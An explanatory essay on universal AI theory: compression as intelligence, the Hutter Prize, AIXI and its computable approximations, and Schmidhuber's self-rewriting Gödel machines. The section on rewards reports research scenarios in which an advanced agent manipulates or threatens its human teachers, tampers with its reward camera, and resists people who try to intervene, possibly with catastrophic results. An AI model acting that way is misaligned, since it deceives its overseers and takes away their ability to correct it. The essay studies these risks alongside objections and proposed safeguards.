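# Lex Fridman's interviews with Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter on universal AI

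## The two interviews, and compression as a measure of intelligence

Universal artificial intelligence is the mathematical study of machines that could, in principle, learn to solve any solvable problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter have worked on it for decades. Lex Fridman, an AI researcher, interviewed both at length about it on his podcast, Schmidhuber in December 2018 (episode 11) and Hutter in February 2020 (episode 75).

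Schmidhuber co-directed IDSIA, a Swiss AI lab, and had helped invent long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network then used in billions of devices for tasks such as speech recognition. In his Lex Fridman Podcast episode, *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he recalls wanting as a teenager to build a machine that would become a much better physicist than he could ever be. Hutter had developed his own theory in Schmidhuber's lab, including AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run. By the time he recorded his episode, *Marcus Hutter*, he was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

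Schmidhuber and Hutter both hold that understanding data means finding a short program that produces it. Hutter says there is no difference between compression, understanding and prediction. If he is right, the size of a compressed file can serve as a rough measure of intelligence. Since 2006 he has offered the Hutter Prize, a cash award for improving the compression of a file of Wikipedia text.

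### The shortest program

Hutter starts from the zip file. A compressor shrinks a file and a decompressor restores it. Pack the decompressor together with the shrunken file and the result is a self-extracting archive: a program that needs no input and prints the original. Some archives are smaller than others, so one can ask how small the smallest possible archive is. Its length in bits is the Kolmogorov complexity of the file:

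K(x) = the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops.

A file of a billion 1s has very low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. The choice of programming language changes a file's complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program written in one language can run in another with an added interpreter, whose length does not depend on the file.

Most files have no short program, because there are 2^n different files of n bits and far fewer short programs. Hutter calculates in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the question-and-answer page for his Hutter Prize, that fewer than 0.4 percent of all files can shrink by even one byte. This is why compressing a zip file a second time doesn't make it smaller. Text, pictures and measurements shrink because they contain regularities, which a compressor has to find.

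A brute-force search will find shorter and shorter archives. It runs every possible program at once, giving the first program half of the computer's time, the second a quarter, and so on. Whenever a program stops, the search compares its output with the file. After some finite time the search will have found the shortest program, but nobody will be able to tell, because some shorter candidates will still be running and no general method can decide whether a running program will ever stop. Any archive therefore puts an upper limit on K(x), but nobody can prove a useful lower limit.

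### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on the same foundation. Hutter explains it by asking what follows a sequence of one hundred 1s.

The prediction uses every program whose output starts with those hundred 1s. One prints 1 forever, another prints a hundred 1s and then a hundred 0s, and infinitely many others also fit. Each program of length L bits gets the weight 2^-L. If the first program takes 20 bits and the second takes 35, the first gets 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the second. The probability of each possible next symbol is the total weight of the programs that would print it next, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This predicts a 1 with near certainty.

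The probabilities from this vote form the universal distribution. Hutter describes it as combining Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits, with Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits. Solomonoff keeps them all and gives the simpler ones more weight.

The method also works for random events. In Hutter's example, a biased coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A program can store the past flips in a code designed for a 60/40 coin, which needs an average of 0.971 bits per flip, compared with one bit per flip for a plain list. The saving is 0.029 bits per flip, or about 290 bits over 10,000 flips, and each bit saved doubles a program's weight. Once the saving exceeds the length of the decoding routine, programs built around a 60 percent coin outweigh the others, and the forecast for the next flip settles at 60 percent heads.

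No computer can carry out the vote, because it includes infinitely many programs and the halting problem makes it impossible to determine which of them would eventually print the observed data. More computing time gives better approximations, but there is no way to know how good they are. Hutter also grants that the argument for simplicity depends on the premise that the world follows simple rules. Given that premise, one can prove that Occam's razor is, in a certain sense, the best one can do. The premise is unproven, and only the record of physics supports it.

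### Science as compression, and the trouble with noise

Schmidhuber reads that record as one long exercise in making data shorter. Kepler had a mass of planetary positions, and found that they lay more or less on ellipses around the sun. Anyone with the ellipse could predict the positions and had to store only the deviations. Newton, and Hooke before him, realized that whatever moves the planets also makes apples fall, so that one law shortened the description of both. Some deviations remained, and Einstein's general relativity removed nearly all of them that anyone could then measure. "The history of science is a history of compression progress," Schmidhuber told the Lex Fridman Podcast. (He also builds this saving of bits into machines, as a reward for learning.)

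Hutter accepts this for the part of science that makes sense of data already collected. He treats designing experiments separately because it involves choosing actions.

Hutter uses the example of a library containing every possible 500-page book to explain how the world can be so complicated when the laws of physics are so short. The first book contains only the letter A, the next differs in its last letter, and so on through all combinations. A very short program can print the whole library, so the library contains almost no information. A few books taken from it contain a great deal, because a program that prints them has to specify which ones. On average, identifying a book takes about as many bits as writing it out. In the same way, the universe may have a short description while Earth has none.

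Schmidhuber and Hutter disagree about randomness. If physics is deterministic and the universe began in a simple state, only one history is possible, and a short address is enough to locate any text in it. The Hutter Prize page applies this to enwik9, the first billion bytes of a fixed copy of English Wikipedia. A program that simulated the universe, located the file (about 100 bits) and printed it (some 10,000 bits) might take up only a few kilobytes. But if quantum events are truly random, history is more like the library, because the program has to specify which of countless possible histories happened. Every chance event that affected Wikipedia adds to the program's length.

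Schmidhuber thinks the universe is probably deterministic. The digits of pi look random, with each three-digit sequence turning up about once in a thousand places, yet a short program computes them all. He suspects that a similar program may lie behind radioactive decay and spin measurements, and argues that scientists must keep looking for it until someone proves that it does not exist. Experiments on entangled particles have ruled out accounts in which each particle carries its own predetermined results, independent of what happens to the other. A hidden program would therefore have to coordinate measurements made far apart, or determine the experimenters' choices along with the results.

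Hutter treats noise as a difficulty that would remain even if the world were deterministic. The throw determines how a die lands, but the calculation is so hard that "one in six" is still the best model. He also points to pseudo-random generators whose pattern no fast algorithm can detect, though the proofs depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. So quantum events might come from a short program that nobody could ever find, and people would still predict them with probabilities, as they do now.

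### Why a better predictor makes smaller files

Practical text compressors at the top of the rankings do not search for programs. They guess the next symbol, and a technique known as arithmetic coding turns the guesses into bits. A symbol to which the compressor gave probability p costs −log2 p bits:

| Probability given to the symbol that came | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 1/256 (no idea which byte comes next) | 8 |
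| 1/4 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |

Doubling the probability assigned to the right symbol shortens its code by one bit. Confident mistakes lengthen the code considerably, since a symbol given a 1 percent chance takes 6.6 bits. The decompressor computes the same probabilities from the text it has already restored, so it can decode each symbol without error.

Developers train large language models to reduce the average of this quantity, −log2 p, over the training text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) works through the equivalence between this training and compression, then uses Qwen3 models as compressors. Hutter similarly told Fridman in 2020 that language researchers ranked their systems by perplexity, a rescaled code length, because systems that compressed well also tended to do well at the actual tasks.

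The formula also shows what Solomonoff induction would achieve if anyone could run it. Suppose a program of L bits correctly describes the source of the data. That program starts with a weight of 2^-L, so the universal distribution gives any sequence at least 2^-L times the probability the true source gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the total penalty for not knowing the source in advance is at most L bits, however long the sequence gets.

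It is less obvious that guessing letters calls for intelligence. Hutter's page has a passage about HTML with twelve words blanked out. Some gaps can be filled by matching patterns, but others require English grammar, and one requires counting the items in a list. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney goes further, arguing that ideal text compression would amount to passing the Turing test, because a program with the true probabilities of human conversation could use them to choose its replies.

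### The Hutter Prize

Hutter launched his prize in 2006 with €50,000 and a file of 100 million bytes. A few days before his interview with Fridman came out, he raised the money to €500,000, switched to enwik9, a file ten times larger, and increased the limits on time, memory and disk space tenfold.

An entry's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the software. If the software didn't count, the contest would be trivial, because an entrant could put all of enwik9 inside a one-gigabyte "decompressor" and submit an empty archive. The Hutter Prize rules count the compressor too, which discourages entrants from doing the learning beforehand and submitting only the results. Each program must run within 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, without a graphics processor (GPU), in 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on a standard speed test. On one core of the organizers'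 Windows laptop, that is about 49 hours.

Hutter gives several reasons for these limits. He wants people with ordinary computers to be able to take part; one of his most successful contestants had to cycle 20 minutes to reach a machine with 512 MB. With unlimited computing, brute-force search would win. He also thinks GPUs disadvantage ideas that do not suit their hardware.

The award is Z × (L − S)/L, where Z is €500,000, L the old record and S the new one. In February 2024 Kaido Orav brought the record from 114,156,155 bytes down to 112,578,322. That is a saving of 1,577,833 bytes, or 1.382 percent, and it earned €6,911. Later that year Orav and Byron Knoll lowered it again. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists these results for enwik9:

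| Date | Program | Total size in bytes | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | phda9 | 116,673,681 | none (starting point) |
| May 2021 | starlit | 115,352,938 | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | €6,911 |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | €7,950 |

Including the four for the older file, the awards total €37,895. The total at the top of the page, €29,945, leaves out the latest award. Over five years the record fell by 5 percent, about the pace Hutter expected when he forecast at most 1 percent a year.

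The 2024 record compresses Wikipedia text to 0.89 bits per character. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character, based on how well people guess it. At 0.6 bits per character, enwik9 would compress to 75 million bytes, so the winning programs may still predict text much less well than a human reader.

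The prize page still showed eight winners at the end of April 2026, though people have been trying to add a ninth. Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex builds on the 2024 winner, and cmix-obias builds on cmix-lex. The developers of cmix-obias made the code 76 percent faster and used the time saved to run a larger LSTM, the type of network Schmidhuber helped invent. They also added a small pretrained correction network whose weights take up 23,002 bytes. Their documentation gives no total size and mentions no award, so the last confirmed record is still the one from September 2024.

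### Outside the limits, and the quarrel over model size

Mahoney runs a parallel ranking for the same file, with no prize money and without the prize's limits on hardware. When he updated it on March 25, 2026, Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* had nncp, a program built on a Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), in first place with 107,261,318 bytes. He (2026), in *tufazip*, then reported 105,388,353 bytes, also with a Transformer. That is 4.9 percent below the 2024 prize record, nearly as much as all the prize's entrants together had gained since 2019. (Mahoney does not count the compressor, so the two scores are not quite comparable.)

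Tufazip's network has 163 million parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up about 326 MB, three times the final score, so He does not include them in the package. It contains a smaller starting network instead, compressed to 4.33 MB. The full network keeps learning as it compresses the text, and the decompressor repeats exactly the same learning as it restores the text, so both arrive at the same weights. On his question-and-answer page, Hutter recommends entering a large network this way and warns that Transformers are too slow for the contest. Tufazip supports both points. According to Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, it needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week to compress or decompress the file.

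He says it ranked second on Mahoney's list when he submitted it on September 7, 2026. By November 21, Downing had counted a dozen programs that could beat its score, all hybrids of a neural network and other methods.

The essayist Gwern thinks the contest as a whole is misdirected. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* grants that counting model size toward the score prevents cheating, but argues that it also excludes the methods that have made AI better, which are huge models trained on huge amounts of text. Suppose a model is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the savings offset the extra size only after 800 trillion bytes (800 TB) of text, which is 800,000 times the size of enwik9. Gwern judges that in twenty years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, beyond giving other researchers a convenient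 test file.

Hutter defends counting the decompressor's size because results that leave it out are hard to trust. A network trained on the whole internet was probably trained on Wikipedia, so it may compress that text well partly because it memorized it. He proposes having such models learn as they compress, or testing them on larger bodies of text.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang and colleagues, 2023), which Hutter co-authored, contains evidence for both sides. It reports using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. Chinchilla compressed image patches to 43.4 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for FLAC, a format designed for sound. This is good evidence that prediction learned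 in one domain carries over to others. But the percentages leave out the model, and at two bytes per parameter Chinchilla is 140 times the size of the uncompressed enwik9. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that language models that compress external text better also tend to score higher on benchmarks. This supports Hutter and Schmidhuber's claim that compression and ability are linked, but it doesn't support counting the model's size, since the correlation appears without it.

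Gwern would instead let entrants train on whatever they like, then score them on next month's or next year's edits to Wikipedia, with a fixed amount of computing for each prediction. Hutter objects to secret test sets because nobody can be sure they haven't leaked, but that worry hardly applies to text that nobody has written yet. Hutter's contest mostly measures how well a program learns, since an entrant has to learn nearly everything from the billion bytes at hand. A score on future edits would also reflect how much text a model had been trained on beforehand, and so how much its owner could spend. To address this, Gwern would give every entrant the current champion's predictions and pay only for the bits saved beyond them.

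## AIXI: the best possible agent if computation were free

Hutter's larger theory is about agents that influence what comes next, as a driver or a chess player does, whereas a compressor has no influence on the text it predicts. He and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the theory starts from that definition. Hutter said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the definition doesn't need to mention memory, planning or creativity, because an agent must have them to do well in many different environments.

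### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn the definition into a number. The agent and its environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The reward replaces any explanation of the goal, much as treats do in training a dog. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ)

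Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the score. The sum covers every environment whose behavior a program can compute, including random environments whose probabilities a program can compute.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all others. A crude program that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. The score also favors choices that are reasonable given the evidence over choices that happen to turn out well. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note, "yes"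 is the intelligent answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. But the agent that would get the highest score, called AIXI, can still be written down.

### Building the agent

Hutter first changes Solomonoff induction by giving the candidate programs the agent's actions as input. A program remains a candidate if, given all the agent's actions so far, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards the agent has received. AIXI uses its whole history, whereas most work on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant, which makes the mathematics easier. Hutter thinks an agent may need to remember a dangerous street it saw once, long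 ago.

Maximizing only the next reward is a bad policy, so Hutter has AIXI maximize the sum of its rewards up to a final step m, the end of the agent's life. Any fixed horizon is too short for some problem. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not nearly enough for chess. With an infinite horizon, a reward of 0.1 at every step has the same infinite total as a reward of 1 at every step, and the agent can put off work forever. Hutter compromises by discounting later rewards so that the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived, which means a five-year-old agent plans about five years ahead.

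Hutter borrows AIXI's planning method from chess. A perfect player would follow every line to the end of the game, assume the opponent always makes the best reply, and work backwards to find the best move now. Most of the world is not an opponent, so Hutter replaces the best reply with an average over everything that might happen. In backgammon the probabilities come from the dice, but in an unknown world nobody has them, so AIXI uses the universal distribution.

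Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits all of this on one line:

```
a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + ... + r_m] × Σ_q 2^-ℓ(q)

where q runs over all programs with U(q, a_1 ... a_m) = o_1 r_1 ... o_m r_m
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k, m | the present step and the last step |
| a_k | the action at step k |
| o_k, r_k | the observation and the reward that follow it |
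| q, ℓ(q) | a program that may describe the environment, and its length in bits |
| U | the universal computer that runs q on the agent's actions |
| max, argmax | the highest value any action can reach, and the action that reaches it |
| Σ over o and r | the weighted sum over everything the agent might perceive next |

It is easiest to read from the right. The last sum gives each possible future the combined weight of the programs that would produce it, and the square brackets hold the rewards in that future. The alternating sums and maxima then work back from step m to the present. (The weights do not add up to one, but rescaling them would not change which action comes out best.)

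Suppose, for example, that only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Action A gives a reward of 1 in both worlds. Action B gives no reward in the 10-bit world and a reward of 4 in the 12-bit world.

With one step left, A has an expected reward of 1 and B has an expected reward of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so AIXI takes A. With two steps left, taking B has an added benefit because the reward reveals which world the agent is in. If B gives 0, the agent switches to A and gets 1. If B gives 4, the agent takes B again and gets another 4.

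| Action tried first | Expected now | Expected in the last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 | 2.4 |

Trying B reduces reward by 0.2 now and adds 0.6 later. AIXI therefore explores without any bonus for curiosity, and stops when the expected later gain no longer exceeds the immediate loss.

### What Hutter claimed, and what he conceded

Hutter calls AIXI a gold standard. Perfect chess by exhaustive search is also impossible in practice, but it gives programmers an ideal to approximate, and he wants AIXI to do the same for general intelligence. He contrasts it with the many frameworks that leave out what turns out to be the hard part. AIXI is complete and, he told Fridman, has no parameters to adjust.

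In the interview, Hutter also said he had proved that AIXI is the most intelligent agent anyone could "build", though only in mathematics. He was more careful in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), where he presented AIXI's universal optimality as a claim he expected to be true and spent much of the paper discussing what a proof would have to show.

Hutter concedes that most of the results for AIXI are asymptotic, whereas for prediction he can bound the errors after any given amount of data. The asymptotic results show that something good happens eventually, but not when. AIXI would also need infinite time to choose a single action. Hutter agrees that a theory of intelligence that included limits on computing would be more useful, but in 2020 he knew of none that was even halfway satisfactory.

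The guarantees are weak partly because Hutter refuses to assume that every mistake can be undone. Proofs about learning agents usually require this assumption so that the agent can return to a situation and try something else. Hutter objects that one second of inattention at the wheel can ruin the rest of a life. His 2003 paper gives an example with two possible worlds, in which the first action leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every later step, or to hell, with 0 forever. Action 1 leads to heaven in one world, and action 0 does in the other. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in, so either action is a disaster in one of them. No agent, including AIXI, can be guaranteed to do nearly as well in both worlds as one that knew which world it was in.

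### Versions that a computer could run

Hutter's first computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t computing steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. Choosing the action with the highest estimate would favor programs that overestimate their reward, so AIXItl first searches all possible proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that provably never do so. Then, at every step, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

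Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within those limits, measured by the reward a program can justify. This measure excludes programs that perform very well but have no short proof that they don't overestimate their reward. The computing time per action grows as t × 2^l. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, a length equivalent to less than 13 characters of text. A computer that ran a billion billion of them a second would need 40,000 years to choose one action, and the search for proofs beforehand typically takes far longer.

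In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) gave up much more generality to get an agent that ran on a workstation. For prediction, they used Context Tree Weighting, a data compression method that predicts each bit from the bits just before it. It averages over a large family of simple models and gives the simplest ones the most weight, so it works like a very small universal distribution. For planning, they adapted Monte Carlo tree search from computer Go. The search samples possible futures from the model, concentrating on actions that look promising.

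The same agent learned several games without being told the rules. In tic-tac-toe it came close to the best possible results after 500,000 steps, taking 4.1 seconds per move, though its opponent moved at random. Kuhn poker, a game with a three-card deck, took 5 million steps against an opponent whose strategy nobody can exploit. The highest average gain possible against that opponent was 1/18 per round. Across the test games, the agent matched or beat two other learning programs.

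The largest test was Pac-Man, played in a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts, where the agent could see only along straight lines and smell food nearby. Nobody knows the best strategy for this version, so how far the agent fell short is unknown. Its model looked back over at most 96 bits, less than four moves at 26 bits each, and it planned only four moves ahead. It also didn't explore as AIXI would. Veness and colleagues had it act at random on a fixed schedule while it learned, and in tic-tac-toe it was still doing so about 60 percent of the time after 500,000 steps.

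In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error alone. By 2015 DeepMind had trained a single design on 49 Atari games, reaching roughly human level on more than half. The design used a neural network that learned the value of each action directly, without a universal distribution or a search through possible futures.

### The choice of programming language

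AIXI has no parameters to tune except the choice of the computer U, which amounts to choosing a programming language. Legg and Hutter argued that this choice hardly matters, because it changes program lengths by at most a small constant.

Small constants can matter for an agent. In the example above, suppose that another language makes the 12-bit program one bit longer. Its probability falls from 0.2 to 0.11, and with two steps left, trying B is worth 1.78, compared with 2 for staying with A. AIXI stays with A and never finds out what reward B would have given. With three steps left, it would try B, which would be worth 3.11 compared with 3 for A. A passive predictor recovers from a poor choice of language because it keeps receiving data whatever it believes, but an agent collects its own data and may never perform the test that would correct it.

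Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how drastically the choice of programming language can change AIXI's behavior. For any simple course of action, such as doing nothing, they choose a language in which a very short program describes a world where departing from that course brings zero reward forever. AIXI will then do nothing for as long as doing nothing brings even a slight reward, because trying anything else seems likely to end all future reward. The Legg-Hutter score also depends on the language, so an agent near the top in one language can be near the bottom in another.

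Leike and Hutter also proved that one of the optimality results from 2003 does not distinguish AIXI from other agents. Hutter had shown that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. The same is true of every agent when all computable environments count, because some environment rewards exactly what that agent does.

One reply is to insist on a natural language, but nobody has a convincing test of which languages are natural. Another is to give the agent plenty of information about the world at the start, which Hutter had suggested in 2003 for other reasons. That would help with most bad choices, but a language can equally favor worlds in which the punishments begin only after the agent has received this information. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI might still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of language. This is hard to reconcile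 with Hutter's statement five years later that there is nothing to adjust.

Other critics reject the preference for simplicity, whatever language is used. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. Hutter's defense depends on his unproven premise that the world is simple.

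### Where the rewards come from

AIXI maximizes whatever reward it receives, and Fridman asked who decides what the reward is. Chess is easy, with a reward of plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. Hutter's next example, which he credits to a textbook co-written by Richard Sutton, is an elevator. If the designer penalizes only the time people spend waiting at the doors, the elevator picks everyone up and never lets anyone out. If the designer also penalizes the time they spend inside, the elevator stops going to the top floor, because on average the trip isn't worth the time.

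For a household robot, Hutter would have the owner give the rewards as the robot works, praising it when it washes the dishes well and punishing it when it doesn't. He expects this to work reasonably well as long as the robot stays below human level. Near human level it "becomes critical", and he compares it to raising children, who respond less and less to rewards as they get older. (He also described an agent that needs no rewards from people because it is paid in information.)

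He did not explain the danger on air, but in 2003 he had written that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get more reward. He was less worried about an agent tampering directly with its own reward signal. He thought this would probably shorten the agent's life, and that AIXI would resist it for the same reason most people avoid hard drugs. In 2012 he still considered this kind of tampering unlikely.

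Ten years later he had changed his mind. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes to 1, the agent has learned that it can get the maximum reward by controlling what the camera sees.

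As with action B, the agent gives up a little reward now for information that may increase its reward at every later step. Survival now counts in favor of tampering. People will want to take the paper away, so an agent with a long horizon has reason to stop them and to keep using resources to make its reward more secure. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that the likely result is catastrophic. Their argument assumes, among other things, that the agent can think of both hypotheses, that it has no strong built-in preference for the harmless one, and that it can defeat people who try to intervene. They suggest ways to avoid this result, such as building agents that imitate people or have very short horizons.

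Alex Turner disputes how far such arguments apply to real systems. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner argues that rewards during training strengthen some of a network's habits and weaken others, and that the network need not end up seeking reward. This is a fair objection to treating every trained system as a small AIXI, but it doesn't apply to AIXI itself, which maximizes the reward signal by definition.

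### An agent outside its own world

In Hutter's equation, the agent sends actions to the environment and receives perceptions back, but does its computing outside the environment. The equation assumes that AIXI will be able to choose an action at every step up to m, but a robot can stop working before then. Hutter's 2003 paper describes one that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then stops for good and can't learn from the mistake. He concluded that robots need some built-in reflexes or a protected childhood.

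A related problem is that AIXI's hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI considers only computable programs and is not itself computable.

While explaining in the interview how AIXI predicts observations from its actions, Hutter mentioned a possible way forward, an "interesting alternative" in which the agent also predicts its own future actions. He offered to come back to it but didn't. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues, develops the idea into an agent called Self-AIXI. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every future step, so it has to search through all those steps to find the best actions. Self-AIXI learns to predict its future actions from how it has acted in the past, and searches only for the best action now.

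In the two-step example, suppose Self-AIXI expects to pick its last action by tossing a coin. Trying B is then worth 1.7 and A is worth 1.9, so it chooses A. It doesn't explore because it doesn't expect to use what it would learn. If it expects to choose its last action well, B is worth 2.4 and A is worth 2, as before, so it tries B. Its behavior improves as it sees itself making better choices. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI ends up performing as well as AIXI.

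Self-AIXI still treats its own behavior and the world as separate things to learn about. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter examined a version that treats actions and perceptions as a single sequence drawn from the universal distribution. They proved that this version has failures that critics had long attributed to AIXI, so merging the two is not enough to prevent them.

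Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues had more success with groups of agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents regard themselves as part of the world and are uncertain about their own actions as well as their surroundings. Such an agent can take its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, so two of them can cooperate where ordinary reward maximizers would betray each other. They can also form consistent predictions of one another, which two AIXIs cannot. No computer could run the universal version of these agents either. The robot's battery also remains a problem, because an agent that has never shut down has no record of a shutdown to learn from.

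## Gödel machines: programs that rewrite themselves after a proof

AIXI learns about the world, but the formula it learns by never changes. Schmidhuber wanted a machine that could also improve how it learns, and wrote his 1987 diploma thesis about it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he complained that much of what researchers now call meta-learning, or learning to learn, is only transfer learning. His example is a neural network that has learned to classify images from 100 databases. To adapt it to a new database, someone retrains only the top layer. The network learns quickly because its lower layers already pick out features that most images share, but the training procedure is the same as before.

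Meta-learning in Schmidhuber's sense means that a system can inspect its own learning algorithm, change any part of it, including the way it makes changes, and learn from the results. Such a system could wreck itself, since one bad edit might destroy its ability to detect bad edits. The Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, can therefore make any change to itself, but only after proving that the change is an improvement.

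### The solver, the searcher and the theorem

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer running two programs, both of which the machine can overwrite. One is a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning program, however poor. The other is a proof searcher. The machine's goal is written as a formula, typically for the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

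The searcher reasons from axioms stored in the software:

| Axioms about | What they state |
|---|---|
| Hardware | how each step of computing changes the memory |
| Rewards and costs | which inputs count as reward, and what actions and computing time cost |
| Environment | whatever is known about how the world responds |
| Initial state | the machine's own starting software, bit by bit |
| Utility | the goal |
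| Mathematics | arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings |

A program can contain a full description of itself without going in circles, just as some programs print their own source code.

The searcher runs short programs that generate proofs, and gives shorter ones more time, so a long proof with a simple pattern can turn up early. These programs also propose rewrites. A rewrite goes ahead only if the searcher proves a theorem of this form:

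expected reward if the rewrite takes over at time t > expected reward if the present software carries on

Time t lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If the machine can't be ready by then, it doesn't switch.

Suppose the solver would earn 100 over the rest of the machine's life if left unchanged, and a rewrite would earn 120. A greedy machine would accept the rewrite. But "the present software" includes the searcher, and if the searcher would soon find a rewrite that brings the total to 150, then keeping the present software is worth 150. With correct axioms, the machine therefore cannot prove that the first rewrite is better. Schmidhuber calls every accepted rewrite "globally optimal" because it beats waiting for any alternative.

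The claim that a Gödel machine's self-rewrites are "globally optimal" is weaker than it sounds. It doesn't rule out a far better program that the machine's current searcher would never reach, and it holds only if the machine's axioms are consistent.

The machine can also replace its goal, but only if it can prove that the new goal is better according to the old one. It could spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware. In a world that rewards repeating one simple action forever, it could delete its own proof searcher.

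### Hutter's simpler version

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter explained the machine using the example of a slow program that finds prime factors by trying every number. The machine spends part of its resources running this program and the rest looking for a faster one that provably gives the same answers. When it finds one, it switches to that program and continues. Hutter's description is narrower than Schmidhuber's design, which allows a rewrite to change the answers if that raises expected reward.

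Hutter said a Gödel machine could not start from AIXI and speed it up, because AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can be exactly equivalent to it. It could start from AIXItl, the computable version, and keep speeding that up. Schmidhuber gives a case where the first improvement would be easy to prove. AIXItl earns no reward during its initial search through proofs. If pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward every time, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the search and press the lever.

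### The price of a guarantee

Schmidhuber told Fridman that another of Hutter's algorithms is already a universal problem solver, but that it isn't practical. His example was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a number of cities without visiting any of them twice. Nobody knows the fastest method. If there is one that takes n^5 steps for n cities, Schmidhuber said, Hutter's algorithm would also take n^5 steps, plus a constant number of steps to find the necessary proof.

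The original paper is less generous. The algorithm that Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes runs three processes at once:

- The first, with 10 percent of the computing time, works through all possible proofs and lists each program that provably solves the problem within some time bound.
- The second, also with 10 percent, calculates those bounds for the case at hand.
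- The third, with 80 percent, runs the program with the lowest bound so far. It allows one step, then starts again with two, four, eight and so on until an answer appears.

For an input x, the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

Here t(x) is the time bound of any program that provably solves the problem, and d and c depend on that program but not on x. The 5 comes from the third process, which starts again with doubled limits and so can take up to four times as many steps as the bound. It runs at 80 percent of full speed, which gives 4/0.8 = 5.

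Schmidhuber left out a multiplicative factor in the interview. His 2003 paper puts it barely above 1, but Hutter couldn't get it below 4, and *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives it as 5. The factor can be much larger. Hutter names the travelling salesman problem as a case where a correct program may have no good time bound that is easy to calculate. In that case the factor is 5 + d, where d is huge. Schmidhuber's example avoids this by assuming the simple bound n^5.

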